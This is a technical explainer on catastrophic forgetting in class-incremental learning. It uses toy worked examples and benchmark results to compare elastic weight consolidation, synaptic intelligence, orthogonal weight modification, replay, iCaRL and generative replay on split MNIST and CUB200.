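A simple example network has three hidden units and two classes, one old and one new, with the constants left out. The old image has hidden activity (1, 1, 0) and the new image has (0, 1, 1), so they share the second unit. The old class's weights start at (1, 1, 0), the new class's weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. The network trains only on the new image, and only the output weights change.

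At first the new image gets a logit of 1 for the old class and 0 for the new one, which makes $p_{old}=0.731$. The first step subtracts 0.731 × (0, 1, 1) from the old class's weights and adds the same vector to the new class's weights. On the old image, the old logit falls from 2 to 1.27 and the new logit rises from 0 to 0.73, so the margin between them drops from 2 to 0.54.

| Steps taken | New image: probability of the correct class | Old image: old logit | Old image: new logit | Old image: margin |
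|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.09 |

After five steps the network misclassifies the old image. It already classified the new image correctly after the first step, and the other four only made it more confident. The steps shrink as $p_{old}$ falls but never change direction, so further training on the new image can only worsen the network's output on the old one.

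If no unit is active for both images, training on the new image does not change the outputs for the old one. For example, if the new image has activity (0, 0, 1), every update goes to the weights from the third unit, which is inactive for the old image. The old image's margin stays at 2 no matter how long training lasts.

Between these cases, the damage is proportional to the overlap. Let $m$ be the old image's margin, and let $d$ be the new image's margin, its new logit minus its old one. Each step changes them in a fixed ratio:

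$$\Delta m=-r\,\Delta d,\qquad r=\frac{h_{old}\cdot h_{new}}{h_{new}\cdot h_{new}}$$

In the example, $r$ is one half, so when the new image's margin rose from −1 to 3.19, the old image's margin fell by half as much.

### Shared and unshared hidden units

Krishnan and colleagues used four types of hidden unit to analyse forgetting: those active only for the first category, only for the second, for both, and for neither. The three hidden units in the example represent three of these types. The first category's image activates the first-only and shared units, so the network classifies it correctly as long as their combined contribution favours output 1.

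Training on the second category can't change the output weights of the first-only units, because those units are inactive on its images. It does change the weights of the shared units, which now have to favour output 2, or at least favour output 1 by less than the second-only units favour output 2. The network forgets the first category if the shared units come to favour output 2 by more than the first-only units favour output 1. In the worked example, the first unit contributed 1 to the old image's margin throughout, while the shared unit's contribution fell from 1 to −1.09.

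To measure how often a network forgets, Krishnan and colleagues trained one with 10 inputs, 30 hidden units and 2 outputs. Each category was a single 10-bit pattern, and the two patterns overlapped in 5 bits. They trained the network on one pattern and then the other, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 4 epochs, and repeated this 100 times. The network forgot the first pattern in 78% of the trials. In the other 22%, the units active only for the first pattern probably had strong enough weights to keep its output correct.

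This experiment trained the hidden layer as well, so units could change type during training. It is tiny, and the researchers say they don't mean it to represent every case of forgetting. It is useful because it shows the same mechanism when the hidden activity is not fixed in advance.

### Turning up the overlap

Researchers can adjust the overlap directly in Patches, a toy data set of four black-and-white images that a network learns two at a time. In the first version, from Krishnan and colleagues, a quarter of the pixels are on in each image. If 15 of those pixels overlap, the other 10 are unique to the image. The network has no hidden layer, so the pixels take the place of the hidden units in the formulas above.

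Tadros and colleagues' network remembered the first digit pair when the two pairs shared up to about 12 pixels, and forgot it when they shared more. Its weights changed as the formulas predict. At an overlap of 14 pixels, training on the second pair lowered the weights from that pair's pixels, including the shared ones, to the old outputs and made their weights to the new outputs positive. Pixels unique to the old images are off in the new ones, so training on the new images should leave their weights unchanged, which is partly why a sleep phase can later restore the first task.

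Forgetting sets in at a threshold because an image can lose part of its margin without changing class. For one old and one new image with equally strong activity, and weights that start at zero, the old image fails once

$$d>m_0\,\frac{1-r^2}{r}$$

where $m_0$ is its margin before the new training. If the network learns both images equally firmly, so that $d$ ends at $m_0$, the break-even point is $r\approx0.62$. For images with 25 pixels on, that is between 15 and 16 shared pixels. Krishnan and colleagues found forgetting only above 15 pixels, and Tadros and colleagues above about 12. Patches has two images per task instead of one, so the close match with the first figure may be partly luck, but the size is right.

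In both datasets, the old and new classes share enough input features that training on the new classes destroys what the network learned about the old ones. Most digits use the middle of the image, and any two bird photographs probably share many of their 2,048 features.

### Is the damage in the output layer or below it?

The loss also reaches the hidden layers. Its slope with respect to the hidden activity is

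$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,w_c$$

For an absent class, the term is $p_c w_c$, so each step moves the new image's activity away from the old class's weights. The layers below process all images, so the old images' activity tends to move too. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this as suppressing the features that predict the old classes. They note that with cross-entropy, the suppression is strong only while the network still confuses new images with old classes. It fades as $p_c$ approaches zero, as in the worked example.

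#### Evidence from the output layer

Some results show that the output layer can cause nearly all the forgetting. In one of Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, the network learned the new classes with ordinary logits but replayed the old ones with cosine logits, which depend only on the angle between the activity and a class's weights. The same trained network scored 0.0% on the old classes and 39.1% on the new when tested with ordinary logits, and 25.3% and 29.4% when tested with cosine logits. The hidden layers were identical in both tests, so the complete failure came from the lengths of the output weights and the constants, which had reached −1.03 for the old classes and +1.03 for the new. The researchers chose this unusual combination to separate the two effects, and ordinary training is less extreme.

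Freezing the hidden layers doesn't prevent forgetting either. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and froze everything below the output layer after the first task. Average accuracy fell from 80.7% after the first task to 5.3% after the tenth, compared with 7.9% after the tenth when all layers kept training. Features learned from only ten classes are poor, which explains part of the low score. But a network that kept its original accuracy on the first ten classes and got every other class wrong would have averaged about 8%, so the output layer must have lost much of its accuracy on those first classes.

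The output-layer slopes also help predict which classes suffer most. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, studied networks that replay an equal number of stored images per old class, and found that some classes still lose far more than others. They measured three quantities in the last layer throughout training. The first is how strongly the new classes' images push on an old class's output weights, the effect derived above. The other two measure how poorly the stored images represent the full original data, one for the class itself and one for the other old classes.

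Together, the three reliably predicted how classes ranked by forgetting. The best single predictor was the mismatch for the class's own stored images. But classes under more pressure from new images also tended to have a larger mismatch, and controlled experiments suggested that the pressure contributes to it. An earlier, simpler predictor, the average logit that new images give an old class before training on them, did much worse, and its correlation with forgetting averaged only 0.25 by the third step on Tiny ImageNet. This makes sense if the damage accumulates over the whole run, since $p_{old}$ changes at every step.

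#### Evidence from the hidden layers

The best-known study of where forgetting happens removed the competition between output units from the start. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and gave each task its own output layer, so that any loss on the first task had to come from the shared layers. They used three kinds of image classifier and ran three tests:

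- They compared each layer's activity before and after the second task, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot.
- They froze the layers nearest the input during the second task. This barely affected accuracy on the second task, so those layers had little need to change.
- After the second task, they reset some layers to their values from the end of the first. Resetting the layers nearest the output recovered much more first-task accuracy than resetting the same number nearest the input.

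Trivedi and Melwani (2026) also found this pattern when they probed a network with a shared output layer, with the drop concentrated in the last of four blocks. Networks for the digit pairs have only two hidden layers, which leaves less room for such a pattern.

Ramasesh and colleagues also proved a general version of the worked example. If the features are frozen after the first task and only the output weights train, the change in an old image's logits can't exceed a limit proportional to the overlap between its features and those of the new training images. Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in this setting, but not sufficient. If the second task repeats the first, overlap is greatest but the network forgets nothing, because the labels agree. Forgetting should be worst at intermediate similarity, where the features overlap but the labels conflict, and the group's experiments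 on CIFAR-10 confirmed this.

This may explain why studies of task similarity reach such different results. In one set-up, a network that had learned to tell two objects apart forgot less if the second task was also about objects. In another, the network first learned two animals and two objects together, and then forgot more about the categories similar to the second task. The first network's training did not require it to represent animals and objects differently, so even an unrelated second task overlapped with its features.

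Masip and colleagues directly varied how much the tasks' features overlapped. Their toy network compresses 80 features into 20 units and has separate output weights for each of five tasks, so here too old and new outputs don't compete. When the tasks used different features, the network forgot almost nothing. When they shared all their features, it lost between 21% and 36% of its accuracy on earlier tasks. Forgetting was worst when the old features were uninformative for the second task, and slightly milder (33%) when the second task used them with the opposite meaning. Masip and colleagues attribute the worst case to the fact that training on the new task doesn't reward keeping an uninformative feature.

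Much of this loss occurred because the old output weights no longer matched the features. At half overlap, accuracy fell by 26%, but the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe fell by only 12%. Even when both tasks used the same features in the same way, accuracy fell by 21%, because training had strengthened the features while the old output weights were still set for the weaker ones.

#### Loss of effective rank on the digit pairs

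Zhu and Jin proposed a different cause, that the hidden layers run out of independent directions. Their measure, effective rank, starts from the singular values of a matrix of hidden activity, which show how much the activity varies along each independent direction. Dividing these by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

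In one experiment, a network with two fully connected hidden layers learned the five digit pairs in sequence. Without protection against forgetting, the effective rank of its last hidden layer fell from about 45 after the second pair to about 12 after the fourth, while forgetting grew. With replay from a store of up to 2,000 images, the rank kept rising until the last pair and the network forgot almost nothing. Learning without Forgetting kept the rank roughly steady, and forgetting stayed low until the fifth pair, when it rose suddenly.

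Zhu and Jin conclude that the collapse in effective rank drives forgetting, but two of their results cast doubt on this. The unprotected network began to forget during the second pair, when its effective rank was at its highest, so the collapse can't have caused the first losses. The recurrent network they tested had a low effective rank under every training method, yet it forgot less than the fully connected one. A low rank may be a by-product of training on an easy two-way choice. Telling a 2 from a 3 takes few directions, and nothing in the loss preserves the others. Losing those directions would hurt accuracy on the old digits, but the cause would be the same missing signal that lowers their logits.

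### Leaving absent classes out of the loss

If the output layer forgets because absent classes have $y=0$ at every step, removing those classes from the loss should help. The slope for an absent class's logit would then be exactly zero, as *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) points out, so its output weights would not change.

Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, introduced the "labels trick", which computes the loss only over the classes whose labels appear in the current batch. It needs no extra information, because the batch already includes the labels. The test stays class-incremental, with all ten digits as possible answers. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) also masks the absent classes in training but not at test time.

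The table shows the final average accuracy, in percent, of networks without any other protection. Masana and colleagues use a version that leaves out all classes from earlier tasks.

| Experiment | All classes so far in the loss | Only current classes in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs, gradient descent (Zeno and colleagues) | 19.46 | 52.71 |
| Digit pairs, Adam (Zeno and colleagues) | 19.71 | 37.52 |
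| CIFAR-100, ten tasks, all layers train (Masana and colleagues) | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks, hidden layers frozen after the first (Masana and colleagues) | 5.3 | 14.4 |

Computing the loss over only the current pair of digits closes about 43% of the gap to joint training (97.53% accuracy) with gradient descent and 23% with Adam. The resulting accuracy with Adam is close to the 38% that Chaudhry and colleagues reported for an unprotected network, which supports the suspicion that their loss also covered only the current pair.

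The gains on CIFAR-100 are much smaller. A network that classified the last ten classes perfectly and forgot the rest would score 10%, so the 10.1% in the third row is weak evidence that the network remembered more. The frozen network gained most, probably because its features could not change and so still matched the old output weights that the mask had preserved. This fits the idea that the mask mainly repairs the output layer. The effect can be larger still with a pre-trained network. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) trains small added inputs to a pre-trained model, and its baseline forgot severely until the researchers added a mask.

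Masking also partly protects the hidden layers, because it removes the $p_c w_c$ terms that push activity away from the old classes' weights. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) combines masking with replay. Its loss on new images includes only the classes in their own batch, which avoids a drastic shift in the old classes' features.

Three problems remain after masking. First, a new logit can still rise on an old image. When the loss includes only 2 and 3, its slopes with respect to their logits add up to zero, so every change to the output weights for 2 comes with an equal and opposite change for 3. These weight changes can't raise both logits on a 0, but they usually raise one, and only one has to exceed the logit for 0 to cause an error. Second, the hidden layers still change. Third, the network never has to choose between a 0 and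 a 2 during training, so it may not learn features that separate them. Masana and colleagues call this inter-task confusion, and changing which output units are in the loss can't fix it.

The trick also needs at least two classes in a batch. If only one class is present, softmax gives it a probability of 1 whatever its logit, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing. The trick therefore doesn't work in the protocol that adds bird species one at a time, unless the network replays other species alongside the new one.

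### Why the task-incremental test shows so little forgetting

In van de Ven and Tolias' task-incremental runs, only the two output units of the current pair are active in training, which amounts to the labels trick. In testing, the network also chooses only between the two digits of the correct pair. These restrictions remove both causes of error in the worked example. The old logit doesn't fall, because its output weights don't train, and the rise in the new logits doesn't matter, because the new digits are not possible answers.

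The only remaining source of forgetting is change in the hidden layers, and much of its effect cancels out. If new training lowers the logits for 0 and 1 equally on an image of a 0, the network still classifies it as a 0. The network misclassifies the image only if the logit for 1 rises relative to the logit for 0 by more than the original margin between them, which is large for most pairs of digits.

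The unprotected network scored 87.19% on this test, while Zeno and colleagues' masked network with Adam scored 37.52%. The masked network trained in much the same way but had to choose among all ten digits. The set-ups differ in other respects, but most of the 50-point gap probably comes from whether the network was given the digit pair at test time. The gap of roughly 12 points between 87.19% and joint training is then an estimate of how much the hidden layers' losses reduced accuracy within a pair.

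The domain-incremental test has no absent class to mask, because every batch contains examples for both output units. Training on 8s raises the logit for "first" on an old 3, and training on 9s raises the logit for "second". Whether the network still classifies the 3 correctly depends on whether its hidden layers represent it more like an 8 or a 9, which may be why scores on this test vary so much between random seeds.

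## Protecting weights and replaying old examples

Later training changes the weights that old classes depend on, and the loss on new images doesn't penalize this. Weight protection limits how far those weights can move. Replay adds images of the old classes, or substitutes for them, to the training data. On the digit pairs, weight protection mostly works if the network is told at test time which pair an image belongs to and fails otherwise, while replay works either way.

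### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. After each task, the method saves the value of every weight and estimates how much the task depends on it. During later tasks, it adds a penalty for moving away from the saved values. In the form that van de Ven and Tolias used, the loss during task $K$ is

$$L_{total}=L_{current}+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i^{(k)}\big(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i^{(k)}\big)^2$$

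Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\hat\theta_i^{(k)}$ is its value at the end of task $k$, and $F_i^{(k)}$ is its importance for that task. The researcher chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$. The penalty strongly pulls a weight with a large $F$ back toward its old value and leaves a weight with $F$ near zero free to move.

The importance $F$ is a quantity from statistics called the Fisher information:

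$$F_i^{(k)}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(\hat y_x\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

$S$ is the set of training images for task $k$, and $\hat y_x$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$. If a small change to a weight would strongly change the probability of the predicted class, the slope is steep and $F$ is large. Squaring the slopes prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling out. The method treats each weight separately, ignoring combinations, because a full table for 478,000 weights would have about 229 billion entries.

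Suppose two weights both equal 1 after the old task, their importances are 1 and 0.1, and $\lambda = 1$. If the loss on the new task is $\frac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-4)^2$, any two weights that add up to 4 solve that task.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | New-task loss | Estimated rise in old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After plain training | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| After EWC | 1.17 | 2.67 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

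Plain training moves both weights equally. EWC mostly moves the unimportant weight, and it solves the new task almost as well while harming the old one about a quarter as much.

Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke and colleagues tested when they introduced the digit-pair split, uses the same kind of penalty but estimates importance during training. At every step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the downhill slope of the loss, which approximates how much that change lowered the loss. It adds up these products over the task and divides the total by the square of the weight's overall movement, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by nearly zero. A weight that lowered the loss a lot while moving little therefore gets a high importance. SI needs only one penalty term, however many tasks there are, as does online EWC, which keeps a running sum of the Fisher information.

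### Orthogonal weight modification

Orthogonal weight modification (OWM), which *Continual Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks* (2018) introduced, restricts the direction of each weight change so that a layer's response to old inputs stays the same. *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020) gives the projector, a matrix that removes the forbidden directions, as

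$$P=I-A\,(A^{\top}A+\alpha I)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

The columns of $A$ are the inputs the layer received in earlier tasks, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is a small constant. If $G$ is the ordinary gradient for the layer's weights, the update becomes $-\eta\,GP$. For an old input $x$, the product $Px$ is close to zero, so the update barely changes the layer's response to $x$.

In the small network from the previous section, the old image had hidden activity (1, 1, 0) and the new image had (0, 1, 1). Plain training changes the new class's weights in proportion to (0, 1, 1), which also raises the new logit on the old image. If we leave out $\alpha$, the projector turns this direction into (−0.5, 0.5, 1). Its overlap with the old image is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so training never changes either logit on the old image. Its overlap with the new image falls from 2 to 1.5, so each step raises the new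 logit on the new image three quarters as much as plain training would.

This protection leaves less room to learn, because later tasks cannot change a layer's weights along any independent direction that its old inputs use. A layer whose old inputs use all directions strongly can hardly learn anything new.

### Replaying stored examples

The simplest form of replay keeps some old images with their labels and mixes them into later training. Van de Ven and Tolias, as well as Tadros and colleagues, weight the two parts of the loss by the number of tasks so far, $N$:

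$$L_{total}=\frac{1}{N}L_{current}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)L_{replay}$$

During training on the fifth pair, the replayed images account for 80% of the loss. A stored 0 has a target of 1 for class 0, so training on it raises the class 0 logit, which training on 8s and 9s lowers.

Tadros and colleagues stored 0.75% of the old data, about 360 digits by the last pair. Average accuracy on the class-incremental test was 79.91%, compared with 19.49% for plain training. Van de Ven and Tolias found that storing even one image per digit beat EWC, online EWC and SI on this test.

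Replay also protects classes unevenly. After 12% of the training steps in Tamajo and colleagues' experiments, the network had heavily forgotten one class but classified another slightly more accurately than when it first learned that class.

iCaRL, a method that Rebuffi and colleagues published in 2017, changes how the system chooses the stored images and how it uses them:

1. It trains the network on the new images together with the stored ones. For old classes, the training targets are the predictions of a copy of the network saved before the new task.
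2. It picks examples of each new class one at a time, so that the average of their hidden activity stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class.
3. To classify a test image, it computes the average hidden activity of each class's stored examples and picks the class with the nearest average.

The last step bypasses the output weights and constants, where much of the forgetting in the class-incremental test occurs. The total number of stored images is fixed, so the share of each class shrinks as new ones arrive. Tadros and colleagues measured iCaRL's accuracy on the digit pairs for several memory sizes:

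| Stored images in total | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 65.5 |
| 200 | 76.9 |
| 500 | 87.3 |
| 1,000 | 90.6 |
| 2,000 | 92.9 |

The gain from adding images shrinks quickly. Going from 50 to 200 adds 23 points, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only two. With about 360 images, iCaRL would probably score a little over 80%. Tadros and colleagues got 79.91% from random images, so iCaRL's careful selection and nearest-average rule seem to add only a few points.

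### Replay without stored examples

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses the new images as substitutes for the old ones. Before training on 2s and 3s, it saves a copy of the network, which can only tell 0 from 1, and records the copy's predictions for each new image. The network then learns the new labels while keeping its predictions for 0 and 1 close to the copy's.

The method softens the copy's predicted probabilities by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. Logits of 2 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. At a temperature of 2, which van de Ven and Tolias used, they give 0.73 and 0.27, so the less likely class has more influence on training.

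Learning without Forgetting (LwF) can only preserve the old network's responses to the new images. On permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels differently, LwF scored 69.84% on the task-incremental test, well below the 81.79% of an unprotected network.

Deep generative replay, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second network to produce images like the old ones. Van de Ven and Tolias used a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into 100 numbers and rebuild the image from them. After training, the rebuilding half can turn random numbers into new images. When a new digit pair arrives, saved copies of the two networks generate and label images of the old digits, and both networks train on a mixture of these and the new images.

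Mistakes can build up in this process. When the classifier trains on the fifth pair, its 0s come from a generator that learned them from an earlier generator's output, and only the first generator trained on real 0s.

A variant of generative replay labels the generated images with softened probabilities, as in LwF. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018) also merges the generator into the classifier by adding backward connections from its hidden layers to the pixels. The merged network took less time to train and scored 92.56% on the class-incremental test, slightly more than separate networks did.

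### The digit pairs under three tests

The table shows van de Ven and Tolias's 2019 results, averaged over 20 runs. With plain training, the same network scored 87.19%, 59.21% and 19.90% on the three tests.

| Method | Task-incremental (%) | Domain-incremental (%) | Class-incremental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| Online EWC | 99.12 | 64.32 | 19.96 |
| SI | 99.09 | 65.36 | 19.99 |
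| LwF | 99.57 | 71.50 | 23.85 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| Generative replay with softened labels | 99.61 | 96.83 | 91.79 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | – | – | 94.57 |

The methods differ by less than one point on the task-incremental test, too little to say much about which is best. On the domain-incremental test, EWC's lead of about five points over plain training is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The methods differ clearly on the class-incremental test, where weight protection scores about 20% and generative replay and iCaRL score more than 90%.

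#### Why weight protection needs the task

On the task-incremental test, forgetting comes only from changes in the hidden layers, which EWC and SI limit.

On the class-incremental test, the new classes also compete with the old ones. In van de Ven and Tolias's set-up, the output units for 2 and 3 are not part of the loss during the first task, so their weights have an importance of zero. These weights can change freely during the second task, and as they grow, the logits for 2 and 3 rise on images of 0s and 1s too.

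Training the new class's weights can cause forgetting even when the old class's weights don't change. Suppose a perfect form of weight protection freezes the old class's output weights in the same small network. The old logit on the old image then stays at 2, but the new logit on that image rises from 0 to 0.73 after one step, 1.62 after five and 2.03 after eleven, when the network misclassifies the image. Without protection, this happened after five steps, so protecting the old weights delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

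Protecting the old weights more strongly would not solve the problem, because the network never learned to tell a 0 from a 2 in the first task. It learned to tell a 0 from a 1, and the penalty preserves that ability.

This also explains why EWC can work in other experiments without being told which task an example comes from. When Tadros and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as the two tasks, each output unit stood for both a digit and a type of clothing, so no output unit was new in the second task. EWC scored 74.55% over the two datasets, compared with 47.18% for plain training.

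#### Why orthogonal weight modification does better

Van de Ven and Tolias concluded that replay seems to be necessary when the network has to infer the task. They did not test OWM. In Tadros and colleagues' experiments on class-incremental digit pairs, OWM scored 77.04%, EWC 20.37%, and SI 21.38%. OWM stores no images, but its projector contains a summary of the old inputs.

OWM most likely succeeds because it also limits the new output units. EWC does not protect the weights to classes 2 and 3 before the network has learned those classes, but OWM stops those weights from changing in any direction that would affect the new units' response to a 0. The new logits on old images therefore stay near their small starting values.

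### The dispute over tuning

In Van de Ven and Tolias's 2018 report, EWC scored 85.48% on the task-incremental test, hardly more than the 85.15% of plain training. In the 2019 report it scored 98.64% with the same network size, optimiser and amount of training, because they had raised the penalty strength by several orders of magnitude.

The cause is the way the Fisher information depends on the network's confidence. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the predicted class's own logit is $1-p$. If a network gives its answer a probability of 0.9, the squared slope is 0.01, but at 0.999 it is 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller. A network trained on two digits is nearly certain about most images, so almost all the importances are tiny.

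In the two-weight example, suppose both importances were a thousand times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights would quickly move to about 2 and 2, as in plain training. The penalty would then pull them towards the better solution so weakly that they would reach only about 1.9 and 2.1 after 2,000 steps. Making $\lambda$ a thousand times larger would restore the original result.

The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on how the code computes the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) compares several methods on the task-incremental digit pairs. With the best penalty for each, accuracy did not differ substantially, and the exact calculation reached 99.12%. But one common shortcut, which averages the gradients over a batch before squaring them, needed a penalty orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A value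 of $\lambda$ copied from another paper can therefore work badly if that paper computed the Fisher information differently.

A larger penalty multiplies all the importances equally, so it can't correct errors in their relative sizes. If the network is nearly certain about most images, their gradients almost vanish, and the importance estimate depends almost entirely on the few images it finds difficult. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) treats these vanishing gradients as a flaw in EWC, online EWC and SI, and proposes a corrected estimate that improved final accuracy by as much as 53.18% over standard EWC in its experiments. The result suggests that poor importance estimates cause some of EWC's failures, in addition to the competition between output units.

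Van de Ven and Tolias also object to the usual way of choosing the penalty, although they used it themselves. They tried each value on the full sequence of five pairs and chose the one with the best test accuracy. A system that really learns in sequence can't do this, because it would have to see the later tasks before deciding how strongly to protect the earlier ones. EWC's 98.64% therefore depends on information that such a system wouldn't have.

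### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent results still follow the same divide between tests. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the Fisher information with less computation, but tests it only on the task-incremental versions of its benchmarks, citing EWC's poor results on the other two tests. The 99.12% above also comes from a task-incremental test, so neither paper shows that EWC now works when the task is unknown.

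*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports accuracy on the digit pairs of 18.7% for plain training, 18.9% for EWC, 16.4% for SI, 24.2% for LwF and 85.9% for replay with 200 stored images per task. The plain-training score is consistent only with the class-incremental test. The paper attributes EWC's failure to its treating each weight separately, which it describes as too coarse an approximation for a network of 235,000 weights. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same approximation works well in a network twice that size when the task is known.

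In the same paper, a method called CFlow scored 92.4%, higher than replay, but a diagnostic test showed that the result came entirely from its pretrained starting weights, not from the mechanism meant to prevent forgetting.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* reports separate scores for the task-incremental and class-incremental tests. Its replay method, DER++, stores old images together with the logits that the network gave them at the time. With 200 stored images in total, it scored 98.6% on the task-incremental test and 71.1% on the class-incremental one. The class-incremental score is lower than the 85.9% above, as expected from the difference in memory, since the 85.9% result used 200 images per task, or 800 by the last pair.

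Cook and colleagues compared three kinds of replay in their Hopfield networks, also on the class-incremental test. Replaying stored images gave 85.6% accuracy, and replaying images from a separate generator gave 74.8%. The third kind gave 75.3% by replaying images that a saved copy of the classifier produced by settling into stable states from random starting points. These images rarely looked like digits, but they raised accuracy by more than 50 points over plain training. To let the classifier generate images, the researchers had to train it partly on rebuilding missing pixels, which lowered its joint-training score from 91.7% to 85.5%.

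EWC can outperform replay when the network receives the task label. *Layers Matter* (2026) compares the two methods on CIFAR-100. At every memory size from 500 to 6,200 images, replay scored higher than EWC in large residual networks but lower in a small network trained from scratch. EWC's scores ranged from about 43% to 60%, far too high for a class-incremental test on 100 classes, so these networks probably had to choose only among the classes of the correct task. Combining EWC with replay also gave good results in some of the networks.

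#### When EWC scores below plain training

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* that EWC did worse than plain training on four of the five digit pairs. The table shows accuracy on each pair at the end of training, with the averages added.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
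|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.4 | 75.9 | 47.4 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 75.7 |
| EWC | 12.8 | 11.5 | 31.8 | 12.0 | 99.8 | 33.6 |
| SI | 93.9 | 92.6 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.0 |

Singh and colleagues don't explain this result or say which test they used. They chose the penalty strength with a small search on the early tasks, which may well have left out the very large values that EWC needs on these digits. But a weak penalty can't explain the scores, because EWC with no penalty is the same as plain training and should have matched the first row. A penalty that was far too strong can't explain them either, because it would have prevented the network from learning the last pair, and the network scored 99.8% on that pair.

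The rows most likely come from different tests. An unprotected network that has to choose among ten digits keeps almost nothing of the first pair, so a score of 67.4% suggests a choice between two digits. Guessing between two digits gives 50%, so a score near 12% would mean that the network had learned to give the wrong answer almost every time. This could happen by accident on one pair, but is very unlikely on three. The EWC row looks much more like a choice among all ten digits, with a nearly perfect score on the last pair and some accuracy left on the others.

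The training may also have differed. The plain network reached only 91.0% on the last pair, which it had just learned, so it was probably undertrained. A network that learns less also forgets less. The EWC and SI code came from the public library Avalanche and could have had different defaults. Singh and colleagues have published their code, so running every method with the same output units would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the table is not good evidence that EWC makes forgetting worse.

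### The two halves of CUB200

In Tadros and colleagues' experiment on the two halves of CUB200, EWC scored 0.0% on the first half and 63.85% on the second, and SI scored 0.07% and 60.01%. Plain training scored 95% on the second half, so the penalties lowered accuracy on the new species by more than 30 points while preserving almost none on the old ones. The penalties probably kept the hidden layers near values that suited the first hundred species but let the output weights for the new species grow.

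OWM did the opposite, scoring 71.4% on the first half and 21.5% on the second. The first hundred species supply about 3,000 training photographs with 2,048 features each, enough to use every direction of the first layer's input to some extent. This would leave little room to learn the second hundred. Each digit pair uses far fewer directions strongly, because images of two digits have much in common.

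Replay of 0.75% of the old data gave the most even result of these methods, with 42.32% on the first half and 51.49% on the second. The first score is surprisingly high, since the roughly 22 stored photographs can cover at most 22 species, and perfect accuracy on those would give only 22%. Nearly half of the score must therefore have come from species with no stored photographs. Replaying a few species may have protected hidden features that the others also depend on. Alternatively, the stored set may have been larger than 22 photographs, since the paper doesn't give the number of bird photographs it used for training.

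#### FearNet

Kemker and Kanan designed FearNet for the protocol that starts with 100 species and then adds one at a time. It has three parts, each modelled on a region of the brain:

- A short-term memory keeps the features of recent photographs and classifies a new bird mainly by its distance to the nearest stored example of each species.
- A long-term network classifies birds and also learns to rebuild its own input, so it can generate examples of old species.
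- A third network estimates which of the two memories to use for a given photograph.

FearNet has a sleep phase every ten sessions. For each old species, it has saved the average activity of the long-term network's most compressed layer and a covariance matrix, which records how the units in that layer vary together. It draws random activity patterns with these statistics, converts them into artificial bird features, and mixes them with the contents of the short-term memory. The long-term network trains on this mixture for 60 epochs, and then FearNet empties the short-term memory.

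On the Kemker measures for CUB200, FearNet scored 0.924 for the original species ($\Omega_{base}$), 0.598 for the newest one ($\Omega_{new}$) and 0.891 for all species so far ($\Omega_{all}$). The joint network in this experiment reached 59.8% accuracy, so an $\Omega_{base}$ of 0.924 means an average accuracy of about 55% on the first hundred species. iCaRL did slightly better on those species (0.942) but worse on the newest one (0.547) and overall (0.864).

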